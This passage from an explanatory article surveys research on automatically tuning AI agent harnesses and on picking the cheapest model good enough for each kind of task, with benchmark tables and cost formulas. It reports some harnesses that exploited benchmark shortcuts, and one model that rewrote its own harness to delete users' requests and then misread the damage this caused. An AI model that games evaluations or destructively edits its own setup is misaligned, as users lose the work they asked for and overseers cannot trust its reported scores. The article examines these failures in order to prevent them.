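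The harness inferred from the number of labels whether a question could have several answers. This didn't lower its score on the three datasets used in the search. A better rule would check whether any labeled example has more than one label. The faulty rule is a few lines of readable code, so a reviewer who knew the new task could have caught it before deployment.

### Tuning on one set of coding tasks and testing on others

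*TransHarness* provides the most extensive evidence for transfer between benchmarks. Xia and colleagues tuned harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested them on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. DeepSWE has 113 long software-engineering tasks, and its repositories don't overlap with those of the tuning tasks. The kinds of work also differ. Features of consumer or business products are the subject of 59% of the tuning tasks, compared with 3% of DeepSWE and 1% of Terminal-Bench.

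The method adds small interventions to an existing harness:

1. **Collect runs.** The original agent attempts each task three times.
2. **Compare a success with a failure.** For tasks with mixed results, an AI looks for the decision that made the difference. It writes a trigger, which determines when the harness steps in, and a piece of guidance for the agent.
3. **Review the guidance.** One draft told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A second AI narrowed this to failures caused by the agent's own change, because a repository may have unrelated ones.
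4. **Replay old runs.** The method checks when the trigger would have fired on pairs of runs from other tasks. It rejects triggers that fire on both runs in at least 90% of pairs, and those that single out successful runs more often than failed ones.
5. **Check the reasoning.** Another AI rejects guidance that depends on the original task's solution or demands a correction without evidence from the current task.

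The reason for steps 4 and 5 is that an intervention's gain on any set of tasks is

$$\Delta = a\,v$$

where $a$ is the share of runs in which it acts and $v$ is its average effect on success in those runs. Either number can change on a new benchmark. A trigger may fire too often or never, and advice that helped in one repository may be wrong in another. Replay checks the first risk, and the review of the guidance checks the second.

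Xia and colleagues tested three models, each in a simple harness and in one built by the model's developer. Success rates rose in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by 1.1 to 7.9 points and 3.5 on average. The two best scores came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which rose from 73.2% to 76.4% on DeepSWE and from 89.9% to 95.5% on Terminal-Bench. The 95% intervals for those gains, −2.4 to 8.8 points and −1.1 to 12.4 points, both include zero. The 12 results together are more convincing, because if the interventions did nothing, all 12 would be gains only about once in 4,000 tries. That figure assumes the results are independent, which isn't entirely true, but a small positive effect is still the most likely explanation.

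They also gave other optimizers the same tuning tasks, model and starting harness. The table shows the change on DeepSWE, and the share of runs that went from failure to success or the reverse:

| Optimizer | Net change | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | −4.1 | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Self-Harness | +0.3 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| TransHarness | +3.2 | 13.0 | 9.7 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the methods recover similar numbers of failures and that theirs breaks fewer successes. Many of these changes may be noise. About a quarter of results changed in Cline's reruns. With that much noise, an unchanged harness would appear to fix about 12.5% of tasks and break about as many, which is close to the result for Self-Harness. The comparison also puts Meta-Harness at a disadvantage, because it tested a single candidate here instead of the usual 60 or so.

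Another of their experiments shows more clearly what kind of instruction carries over. They kept the triggers but replaced the guidance with a fixed correction, so the harness told the agent what to do instead of what to check. The score on DeepSWE fell to 65.5%, well below the original harness's 73.2%. Advice to reexamine a decision can apply in a new repository even when the right decision there is different.

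*Evo$^2$* (2026) tested transfer among three coding benchmarks by tuning harnesses on each one and testing them on the other two. Its harnesses had the best score in five of the six comparisons. These comparisons, like the tests of *TransHarness*, cover only coding and command-line work, so they don't support claims about other work, such as customer service.

### Changing the benchmark during the search

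Some patterns in a benchmark appear in all its tasks, including the held-out ones. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, where agents answer questions about US Treasury documents. In those documents, a table directly follows 95.2% of unit statements such as "in thousands of dollars". A harness that tells the agent to look just above each table for its unit will do well on held-out questions too, but may fail on documents with a different layout.

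Their method, Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution (CHASE), sets a second AI against the proposer. After each new harness, this AI, called the Challenger, writes a program that alters the benchmark's presentation, for example by changing the format of search results. The questions, answers and evidence have to stay the same, and automatic checks enforce this. For an altered version $b$, the lost gain is

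$$\Delta_b = G_{\text{original}} - G_b$$

where each $G$ is the new harness's lead over the starting harness on that version. If fresh tasks confirm a large loss, CHASE keeps the altered version. Later harnesses may then lose at most 5 points of their gain on it.

In the first round on OfficeQA, the new harness scored 8.2 points higher than the original. After the Challenger changed the format of the search results, the new harness scored 5.1 points lower than the original. Both figures are imprecise because the test had only 49 questions, but the reversal shows how much a small formatting change can matter. CHASE rejected the new harness and all candidates from the second round.

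The largest measured effect is on Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks in which Zhu and colleagues planted shortcuts that they could later remove. HarnessEvolve is another optimizer, which validates its edits on held-out tasks but doesn't alter the benchmark:

| Harness | With shortcuts | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

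With the shortcuts in place, HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points and CHASE gained less. With the shortcuts removed, HarnessEvolve gained only 3.0 points and CHASE gained 23.1, and CHASE's lead was statistically significant. Before any tuning, removing the shortcuts cut the model's score from 81.9% to 15.2%, which shows that the model relied heavily on them. Shortcuts in real benchmarks are probably weaker.

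The effects on real benchmarks are smaller. On held-out OfficeQA questions, neither optimizer gained more than 1.5 points. On a separate release with different documents, CHASE scored 30.4%, the original harness 27.0% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%. CHASE's lead was statistically significant only over HarnessEvolve.

On SWE-Bench Pro, changing the format of the issues and tool outputs cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points, while CHASE kept 10.5 of its 11.4 points. With 21 tasks run five times each, those drops are equivalent to five fewer successful runs for HarnessEvolve and one fewer for CHASE. CHASE had also used this kind of alteration to choose its harness, and HarnessEvolve had not. A fairer test would use alterations that were new to both optimizers.

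### Mixing benchmarks in every batch

A search that has to improve several benchmarks at once should be less likely to favor an edit that helps only one of them. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tried this, starting with a 49-line harness. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, covering command-line work, phone apps, documents, banking support and programming. The same model then read all 60 runs and rewrote its own harness. It could add at most 500 lines of code in the first round and 100 in the last. In earlier trials without a limit, the harness had accumulated rules that applied only to individual tasks.

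GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5 points on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks used in the search. It gained an average of 12.5 points (95% interval 8.6 to 16.3) on five other benchmarks.

Most of that came from BrowseComp-Plus, where success rose from 34% to 90%. The starting harness passed the entire output of every command to the model. A broad search of a large document collection could return tens of millions of characters, and 65 of the 100 tasks crashed for this reason. The new harness shortened long outputs, and the agent then solved 57 of those 65. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, which could be luck.

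This is real transfer, because the model had added the shortening after failures on other benchmarks. But Codex, an existing harness with the same kind of protection, scored 93% on BrowseComp-Plus and about the same as the new harness overall. The search repaired a defect that a developer can avoid by starting from an established harness. Xu also didn't compare mixed batches with batches from one benchmark, so we can't tell how much the mixing helped.

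Mixed batches also don't prevent the search from making a harness worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's harness ended up scoring 9.2 points lower than it started, even on held-out tasks from the benchmarks used in the search. Luna had added code that deleted old messages, including the users' requests, to save space. This made runs longer, which Luna attributed to the agent repeating useless steps, so it cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The procedure had no validation set to catch these changes.

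A later stage of the experiment showed that rerunning old tasks can fail to catch regressions. GPT-5.6 Sol tuned its harness on a sixth benchmark while rerunning 20 tasks it had already solved. One new rule made a category of phone-app tasks impossible, and the score on that benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. The rerun tasks happened to include none from that category.

### Keeping only edits that help elsewhere

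Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) put more effort into selection in *AutoSaddler*, taking their search, validation and final test sets from different groups of tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the proposer learns from one repository, validation uses two others, and the final test uses three more.

An edit first has to raise the score on the small batch of tasks that prompted it. The new harness then runs on the validation set. Another AI compares the runs before and after the edit, and records which tasks the edit fixed, which it broke and why. The proposer uses these records to combine useful edits from different versions. The final harness is the version with the best validation score.

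The optimized harnesses beat their starting points by 9.0 points on GAIA2 (tasks in simulated phone apps), 9.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. To measure the effect of selection, Park and colleagues repeated the GAIA2 search without the validation set and the records:

| Version | Success on GAIA2 test tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting harness | 53.0 |
| AutoSaddler | 62.0 |
| AutoSaddler without this selection | 50.6 |

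The 11.4-point difference comes from comparing one search of each kind. A second full search reached 58.6%, so results vary by a few points between searches, but that variation is probably too small to explain the difference.

Both versions fixed similar numbers of validation tasks, but the version without selection broke more tasks that had worked before. In one round, it added a tool for progress messages and directed the agent to use it instead of the ordinary tool for messaging users. After that, the share of previously solved validation tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%. The full version once proposed a similarly broad edit but rejected it.

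This remedy has the clearest measured effect on a real benchmark, but it was tested on new repositories and simulated users, not on a new benchmark. A team can apply the basic idea with little effort by validating on a different customer, repository or document collection from the one that supplied the search tasks.

### Freezing the harness and swapping the model

The simplest test of transfer between models is to tune a harness with one model and run it unchanged with another. Park and colleagues did this on GAIA2, where the harness tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 raised Opus's score by 9.0 points over the starting harness and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 5.6. Lee and colleagues' math harness helped all five models they tried, though most of the gain came from looking up worked examples at all. These results are encouraging, but they cover very few tasks and pairs of models.

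Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, describe the harnesses in their benchmark as transferable across models. A proposer has to build one harness for web research, office work and general assistance, and the final score comes from 448 held-out tasks. In the experiment on transfer, they used three different models to solve the tasks. These are the overall scores with two proposers:

| Model solving the tasks | Starting harness | Qwen3.7-Max as proposer | GLM-5.2 as proposer |
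|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

However, Huang and colleagues ran a new search for each model. The table therefore shows that the same procedure can improve harnesses for several models, but not whether a finished harness carries over to another model. The gains are also likely to be larger than they would be on ordinary tasks, because the researchers selected tasks whose results had tracked the quality of earlier harnesses.

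Even with a fresh search, the overall score can rise while one part of it falls sharply, so a team that checks only the overall score could ship a harness that is much worse at some tasks. When Qwen3.7-Max built a harness for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose by 4.7 points, but the score on the 64 general-assistance tasks, which require three successes in a row, fell from 73.4% to 46.9%, a loss of 17 tasks. The experiment ran only once, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

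### What happens when a new model comes out

How much a harness can help depends on the model's own mistakes. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured this for six models on SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (using outside software tools) and SkillsBench (tasks with written procedures, called skills). The harness changed as the agent worked through the tasks, and each task counted before the AI editing the harness could learn from it. The table gives each model's score with the original harness, followed by its best score with a changing one:

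| Model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0 | 3.6 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0 | 25.0 → 29.3 | 4.7 → 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0 | 28.0 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4 | 42.4 → 46.0 | 5.8 → 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0 | 54.0 → 57.2 | 24.4 → 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 61.0 → 64.6 | 25.6 → 31.4 |

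Lin and colleagues conclude that models of medium ability gain the most. This fits the results on SWE-bench Verified well and those on the other two benchmarks loosely. On SkillsBench, the weakest and strongest models gained the same amount. The reported gains are also somewhat too high, because each is the best result from three different editors.

Weak models have more failures left to fix than strong models, but they often can't use the help. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. In one run, it placed the request to load a skill inside a longer command, so the software never recognized the request. When Qwen3-32B did load a skill, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. It also followed them less closely as a run went on. A language model that rated adherence from 0 to 1 gave Qwen3-32B 0.52 just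 after loading and 0.13 at the end, while Opus went from 0.89 to 0.80.

The choice of editor mattered much less. The best and worst of the seven editors differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the small Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as Opus 4.6. In HarnessOpt-Bench, by contrast, stronger proposers built much better harnesses. The results probably differ because Lin and colleagues allowed changes only to skills, prompts and memories, while HarnessOpt-Bench let proposers rewrite the program. A small model can write a sensible list of steps, but a weaker model can make serious mistakes with code, as Luna's deleted messages show.

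*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at which mistakes the harness edits correct. The researchers ran the same optimizer on bug-fixing tasks in eight programming languages with three models, using 20 tasks for each search and 50 held-out tasks for each test. Most of the resulting harnesses did better than the minimal one they started from. Many of the edits dealt with a few careless habits, such as submitting code that didn't compile or never running the relevant test. Code that didn't compile made up 70% of the detected mistakes in C++ but under 10% in Go.

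The gains were close to zero in Python for every model, and in nearly every language for GPT-5-mini. Yang and colleagues explain that the models already had good habits in Python and that GPT-5-mini made few mistakes from bad habits in any language. Its remaining failures came from looking in the wrong place or misunderstanding the bug, which a reminder to compile doesn't fix. Each model edited its own harness, though, so GPT-5-mini may also have gained little because it edited its harness poorly.

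A harness tuned for one programming language helped with another in 18 of 20 pairings, but in 14 of the 20 it did worse than one tuned for that second language. A single harness distilled from all of them kept 48% to 68% of the gains from the specialized harnesses in Java, C++ and TypeScript. General habits such as running the failing test transferred, but commands and folder layouts did not.

A stronger model may make some of the edits in a tuned harness unnecessary, because it no longer makes the mistakes they correct. Instructions left in the prompt still take up space and may interfere with something the new model does well. A smaller model may ignore the instructions altogether. When a new model comes out, a team should run its eval with both the tuned harness and a plain one. If the plain harness does as well, the team can drop the old edits and start again from the new model's failures.

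### Real use

The experiments by Kim, Xia, Zhu, Xu, Park and their colleagues all use benchmark scores as their final measure. A gain on several benchmarks makes a gain in real use more likely, but benchmarks can share features that real work lacks.

For example, one of the most common harness edits in Yang and colleagues' study was an instruction never to modify test files. The instruction is sound on these benchmarks because the grader later installs its own tests, and the installation can fail if the agent has changed the same files. The rule would transfer to any benchmark with the same kind of grader. But programmers are often supposed to update a function's tests when they change how it behaves, so the rule could make the agent worse at its actual job.

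A company can check this by sending a random half of its live requests through the old harness and the other half through the new one. Reviewers who don't know which harness handled a request can then grade the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65%, the company would need about 1,500 graded requests from each half. Real requests can't usually be repeated from a clean start, so the company can't use the paired comparisons that reduce the number of runs a benchmark test needs.

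## Measuring how capable a model each task needs

A company can also use the eval suite it built for tuning to find tasks that a cheaper model could handle. Most agents do both easy and hard tasks, and a company that uses one strong model for everything pays the same high rates for requests a weak model would get right. To save that money without losing quality, the company has to know how capable a model each kind of task needs.

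### The sufficient model

The company first sets a floor, the lowest success rate it will accept on a class of tasks. The sufficient model for that class is the cheapest one whose success rate meets the floor with enough confidence:

$$m^*_c = \underset{m\,:\,L_{m,c}\,\ge\,f_c}{\arg\min}\ \text{cost}_{m,c}$$

Here $f_c$ is the floor for class $c$, and $L_{m,c}$ is a lower confidence limit on model $m$'s success rate, such as the value that the true rate exceeds with 95% confidence. Using this limit instead of the measured rate makes the company less likely to pick a cheap model that scored well by chance.

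When the floor is high, this caution often rules out models that are good enough. To meet a floor of 90% with 95% confidence, a model has to solve 49 of 50 tasks, or 96 of 100. Even a model that never fails needs at least 29 tasks to qualify. A model with a true success rate of 95% is above the floor, but it would pass the 50-task test only 28% of the time and the 100-task test 44% of the time. A company with few eval tasks will therefore often pay for a stronger model than it needs.

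Besides a quality floor, Lei, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) mention two other possible criteria in *Model routing is an evaluation problem*: the highest quality under a cost limit and the best ratio of quality to cost. They work at Mercor, which sells evals. A floor suits work where failures do real harm, because it prevents a low price from making up for poor quality.

### Running every model on every task

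The direct way to find which model is sufficient for each task is to run every candidate model on every task in the suite, several times if possible. The developer records whether each run succeeded, what it cost and how long it took.

Here is an invented sweep for the shop's support agent, with 100 tasks in each class. Of the shop's real requests, 70% ask where an order is, 25% ask for a refund and 5% dispute a charge. The last column weights the classes by those shares:

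| Model | Cost per attempt | Order status | Refunds | Disputed charges | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $0.01 | 98 | 94 | 40 | 94.1 |
| Medium | $0.04 | 99 | 97 | 79 | 97.5 |
| Large | $0.20 | 99 | 98 | 96 | 98.6 |

If the shop applied a 90% floor to the average alone, it would choose the small model for everything. That model gets three out of five disputes wrong, but disputes are too rare to affect the average much. With a 90% floor for each class, the sufficient model is the small one for order status, the medium one for refunds and the large one for disputes. The small model's 94 on refunds is above the floor, but a model with a true rate of exactly 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time, so the shop could run more refund tasks before ruling the small model out.

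The result depends on how the developer divides the tasks into classes. The average score for a broad class can hide failures just as the overall average does, and a narrow class may contain too few tasks to show that any model is good enough. The shop must also be able to tell which class a request belongs to before the work starts.

If the tasks are all about equally hard, one model may be enough. Lei and colleagues show results for one agent where several mid-priced models scored within a few points of the most expensive one. Their example is an agent that sorts internal support requests and drafts replies from known policy.

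Public leaderboards can suggest models to test, but the test tasks should come from the job the model will do. In *Building an eval harness for model selection and regression monitoring*, Butts (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could replace Gemini in a chatbot about bus performance. The model has to choose among a few data tools and return a short answer, sometimes with a map or chart. Butts built a small eval around those tasks because published benchmarks generally don't match such specific work.

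### A sweep of ten models

In July 2026, Arize tested ten models on 40 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with six attempts at each task. Arize sells evaluation tools, and its partner in the test, Fireworks, hosts several of the open-weight models. These are the success percentages and costs for five of the models:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
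|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 | 32 | 14 | 33 | $0.018 | $0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69 | 48 | 8 | 40 | $0.026 | $0.063 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73 | 43 | 21 | 42 | $0.163 | $0.384 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 75 | 51 | 67 | $0.424 | $0.636 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 | 72 | 32 | 66 | $0.441 | $0.670 |

On easy tasks, GPT-5.5 did no better than models costing a fraction as much, which supports Arize's conclusion that paying for a frontier model gains nothing on such tasks. But the conclusion doesn't hold for Kimi K3, which costs about the same as GPT-5.5 and solved every easy task on every attempt. Kimi K3 is the only model in the table that reached 90% reliability on easy tasks, and no model reached 90% on medium or hard tasks.

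Even Kimi K3's perfect score isn't enough to establish 90% reliability. The published percentages fit a split of 8 easy, 20 medium and 12 hard tasks, and 8 tasks are too few to show much about easy work in general. Arize also chose tasks that some models pass and others fail. This leaves out work that every model can do, so the sweep probably understates how often a cheap model is enough.

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average but suit different work. Vals AI's *Vals-Smith* reports a similar result from tests on the code of Apache Spark, a data-processing system. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 49 of 58 tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 48, but each solved at least five that the other missed, for a combined total of 54. Some of those differences are probably random variation between runs. Grok 4.5 solved 47 tasks at $0.71 per task, against $2.46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's two-task lead could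 easily be luck, so a developer has little reason to pay more than three times as much on these tasks unless the minimum acceptable success rate is very high.

### Cost per success

The last column of the Arize table divides the average cost of an attempt, $c$, by the success rate, $p$. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, one success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, at an average cost of $c/p$. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines its measure the same way, as the expected cost of one successful output for a given problem. It also includes a human expert among the options, which is useful because no model may meet the floor on some tasks.

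A model's cost per success can differ greatly from what you would expect from its list price. In Arize's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest cost per success, at $1.233, while the smaller Flash-Lite had the second-lowest. Flash succeeded only 23% of the time, and in 91% of its failures it had used up its whole token budget.

But cost per success can make a model look more useful than it is. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b is about 12 times cheaper than GPT-5.5. Yet it solved only 8 of the 40 tasks on at least four of six attempts, while GPT-5.5 solved 25. Retrying adds cost, and it helps only on tasks that a model solves some of the time.

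### What a failure costs

Cost per success also leaves out what failures cost beyond the wasted attempts, such as any work needed to find the mistake and repair the damage. Amazon's figures for Ergo, an open-weight model it released in December 2026, show how much this can matter.

Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of the training data. Ergo solved 65.4% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's cloud division puts this at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which implies about $14.10 per task for Opus. Dividing cost by success rate gives $2.16 per solved task for Ergo and $16.53 for Opus, so Opus appears to cost nearly eight times as much.

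Now let $F$ be the average cost of a failure to the company, including the cost of noticing it. The expected total cost of giving a task to a model is

$$c + (1-p)F$$

Setting this equal for the cheap model $A$ and the expensive model $B$ gives the failure cost at which they break even:

$$F^* = \frac{c_B - c_A}{p_B - p_A} = \frac{14.10 - 1.41}{0.853 - 0.654} \approx \$64$$

Opus is cheaper than Ergo if a failure costs more than $64, which is the cost of 38 minutes of debugging by an engineer at $100 an hour. If automatic tests catch every failure and a second attempt by Opus then solves the task, a failure adds only about $14 and some delay, so Ergo is cheaper. For gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.5 in Arize's test, the break-even cost of a failure is only about $1.20, even though their costs per success differ by a factor of 12.

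The break-even point applies only to this class of tasks. On DeepSWE, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 71.3%, so a company may lose nothing by using Ergo for similar work. On Amazon's internal Ultra Long Horizon benchmark, Ergo scored 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. Amazon sells Ergo and has no reason to exaggerate a rival's lead, so the gaps in favor of Opus are fairly credible. It does have a reason to exaggerate Ergo's tenfold cost advantage, which also may not hold for other work.

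*Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* reports a smaller saving. Bien ran each model once in an agent that turns podcast transcripts into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on how the text was cached, and Opus cost $1.04. Both finished the job, but Opus supplied 32 verified links and Ergo supplied 20. Opus also asked whether to leave a personal topic about the guest out of the summary, while Ergo included it without asking. An eval that checked only whether the agent produced a summary would rate the two runs equally.

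### A cheap model that takes 37 minutes

A model can meet the quality floor and still be too slow. *Is the cheap model good enough?* (Bennett, 2026) describes a test at Arize that began with a claim about a harness called GVS5H. In this harness, one model call acts as a manager and writes a plan. Another call suggests approaches, and the manager then assigns one piece of work at a time. Each call starts with a fresh context and shares information with the others only through a few files.

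In the paper on the harness, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small model, improved from 84.2% to 93.0% on 100 hard programming problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.4% with a single call per problem. One pass through the problems cost $5.76 with the small model and $61.11 with Fable 5.

Bennett's own agent solved similar problems with a single call to Claude Opus 5.5. He replaced it with Qwen3.8 Flash in the new harness, ran both versions on a set of problems from the agent's past traces, and compared three results:

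| Measure | Qwen3.8 Flash in the GVS5H harness, compared with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Pass rate | Similar |
| Cost per solved problem | Two cents lower |
| Median time per problem | 37 minutes, against 21 seconds |

The cheap setup took more than 100 times as long. It saves two cents but adds about 37 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if an hour of waiting costs the user less than about three cents. That might be true for a job that runs overnight, but not for a programmer waiting for an answer. A requirement should therefore include a time limit as well as a minimum success rate.

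The saving was much smaller than in the original paper, partly because Bennett compared the small model with a different large one. His test problems mix the agent's past successes and failures. If failures are more common among them than in normal use, the test makes the existing model look worse than it is. The article demonstrates Arize's product, so the company has an interest in persuading developers to run such tests, but it has no obvious interest in which model wins.

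### Predicting success from ability and difficulty

A full sweep gets expensive. Arize's 2,400 runs cost $626 for only 40 tasks, and a developer has to add runs whenever a new model comes out. A sweep also gives no results for tasks outside the suite. Several methods are meant to predict success without running every model on every task.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, assigns each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. The chance that the model solves the task is

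$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $a$, the task's discrimination, determines how sharply the chance rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With $a = 1$, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time.

The formula can also turn a success floor $f$ into a required ability:

$$\theta \ge b + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

With $a = 1$, a floor of 90% requires an ability 2.2 units above the task's difficulty, and a floor of 99% requires 4.6 units. Raising the floor can therefore rule out a model that handles most of the tasks well.

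To use the method, a developer fits the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties to a table of past results. The developer can then estimate a new model's ability from its results on some of the tasks and use the formula to predict its results on the rest. A new task is harder to handle because it has no difficulty value until some models have tried it. IRT-Router tries to solve this by estimating difficulty from the request. Agrawal and Gupta (2025) write in *LLMRank* that it works well when there is little earlier data.

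The basic formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which implies that the more capable of two models is at least as likely to succeed at every task. That assumption failed in Arize's test, where Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5 by 31 points on easy tasks but lost to it by 19 on hard ones.

### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, uses many scales instead of one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*. It works in three steps:

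1. **Rate the tasks.** A language model follows 18 written rubrics to rate how much each task demands, from 0 to 5 or higher. The scales cover several kinds of reasoning and knowledge, as well as features such as how unusual the task is.
2. **Measure the models.** A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.
3. **Predict new results.** A statistical program learns from the ratings and past results, then estimates the chance that a given model will solve a new task.

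This avoids the problem of the missing difficulty value because the ratings depend only on the task's content. Low ability on one scale can also explain why a model with a good average fails at a particular kind of work.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 63 kinds of task. Their predictions from demand ratings were better than those of a fine-tuned language model and of a program that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks missing from the training data, which is good evidence that demand ratings help with unfamiliar questions. But each task was a question answered in one response, so the result may not extend to agents, whose difficulties often appear only after they start work.

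### Predicting from readable features of a request

LLMRank also describes each request in terms that people can read, such as its type, its apparent difficulty, the knowledge it requires and the expected form of the answer. It adds the output of a small model that attempts the request. A neural network then predicts a utility for each candidate model:

$$u_j(x) = q_j(x) - \lambda c_j$$

Here $q_j(x)$ is the quality of model $j$'s answer to request $x$, $c_j$ is the model's cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. With $\lambda = 0$, the network's choice depends only on quality.

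Agrawal and Gupta trained and tested it on RouterBench, a collection of prompts from public benchmarks with saved answers from 11 older models. These are the results on 5,193 test prompts:

| Choice of model | Average quality | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for everything | 81.2% | $17.24 |
| LLMRank, quality only | 84.3% | $5.78 |
| LLMRank, balanced | 79.4% | $1.41 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 94.5% | $1.27 |

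The balanced version came within 2 points of GPT-4 at about a twelfth of the cost. So readable features can predict a lot about which model will do well, at least on requests like those in the training data.

The last row shows what a perfect choice would have achieved, but no method could reach it, because some of the correct answers were lucky. Mistral-7B was the cheapest model to give the best answer on 28.9% of the prompts. But it scored only 27% on MMLU and 26% on HellaSwag, the two largest benchmarks, where guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. A model that guesses correctly counts as the best choice in hindsight, even though it may not be able to answer similar questions.

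The test prompts also come from the same ten benchmarks as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar kinds of work, though the scores on benchmarks with few prompts give a hint of it. On a set of programming problems that makes up about 1% of the data, the quality-only version scored 74.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.2%. On a still smaller set about bias, the scores were 56.3% and 60.8%. Agrawal and Gupta attribute these weaker results to the lack of training examples.

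The difficulty of an agent's task can be hard to judge from the text of the request. Lei and colleagues give the example "Fix the failing login flow", which might need a one-line change or three hours of investigation. They report, without publishing figures, that in Mercor's internal tests, programs that classify requests by difficulty tended to overfit to the tasks used to tune them. The login example suggests why, since a program can't learn to recognize difficulty from a request if the cause is in a log file that nobody has opened yet.

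### Requirements for individual steps

A single agent run can include both easy and hard steps. For example, a support agent might sort the ticket, search for the relevant policy, calculate the refund and write a reply. A cheap model may be good enough for some of these steps even if it can't handle the whole job.

Okamoto, Erol and Riedl (2026), in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows*, estimate the requirements of each step with a system called Topaz. It combines two profiles:

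1. **What each model can do.** A language model estimates how much each public benchmark depends on eight skills, such as logical reasoning, tool use and writing. Topaz combines these weights with published scores to give model $m$ a capability $C_{m,s}$ between 0 and 1 for each skill $s$.
2. **What each step needs.** A language model reads the description of step $t$ and estimates its complexity $k_t$ and the share $R_{t,s}$ of each skill in it. The shares add up to 1. It also estimates quality sensitivity, which is how much a poor result on that step would matter. Developers can adjust this last number.

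The match between a model and a step is

$$\text{Match}_{m,t} = \sum_s \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C_{m,s}}{k_t R_{t,s}}\right) R_{t,s}$$

For example, a step that is 60% logical reasoning and 40% tool use, with a complexity of 1.5, requires levels of 0.9 for reasoning and 0.6 for tool use. Mistral Small 3.1, with capabilities of 0.578 and 0.544, gets a match of 0.75, while Claude Opus 4.5 exceeds both levels and gets 1. Ability beyond the required level doesn't raise the match, so a cheap model can score as well as an expensive one on an undemanding step.

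However, the formula treats a skill's share of the step as the level of skill required. If a step of the same complexity used all eight skills equally, each required level would be only 0.19, and Mistral Small would get a perfect match, even though a step that needs eight skills could easily be harder than one that needs two.

Topaz then weighs the match against the price, according to the step's quality sensitivity and an overall cost sensitivity that the developer chooses. Okamoto and colleagues tried this on a customer-support agent with six steps:

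| Step | Cost sensitivity 0 | Cost sensitivity 0.5 | Cost sensitivity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the ticket | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral Small 3.1 |
| Search the knowledge base | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small 3.1 |
| Diagnose the technical problem | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Calculate the refund | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small 3.1 |
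| Draft the reply | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small 3.1 |
| Summarize the case for a person | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral Small 3.1 |

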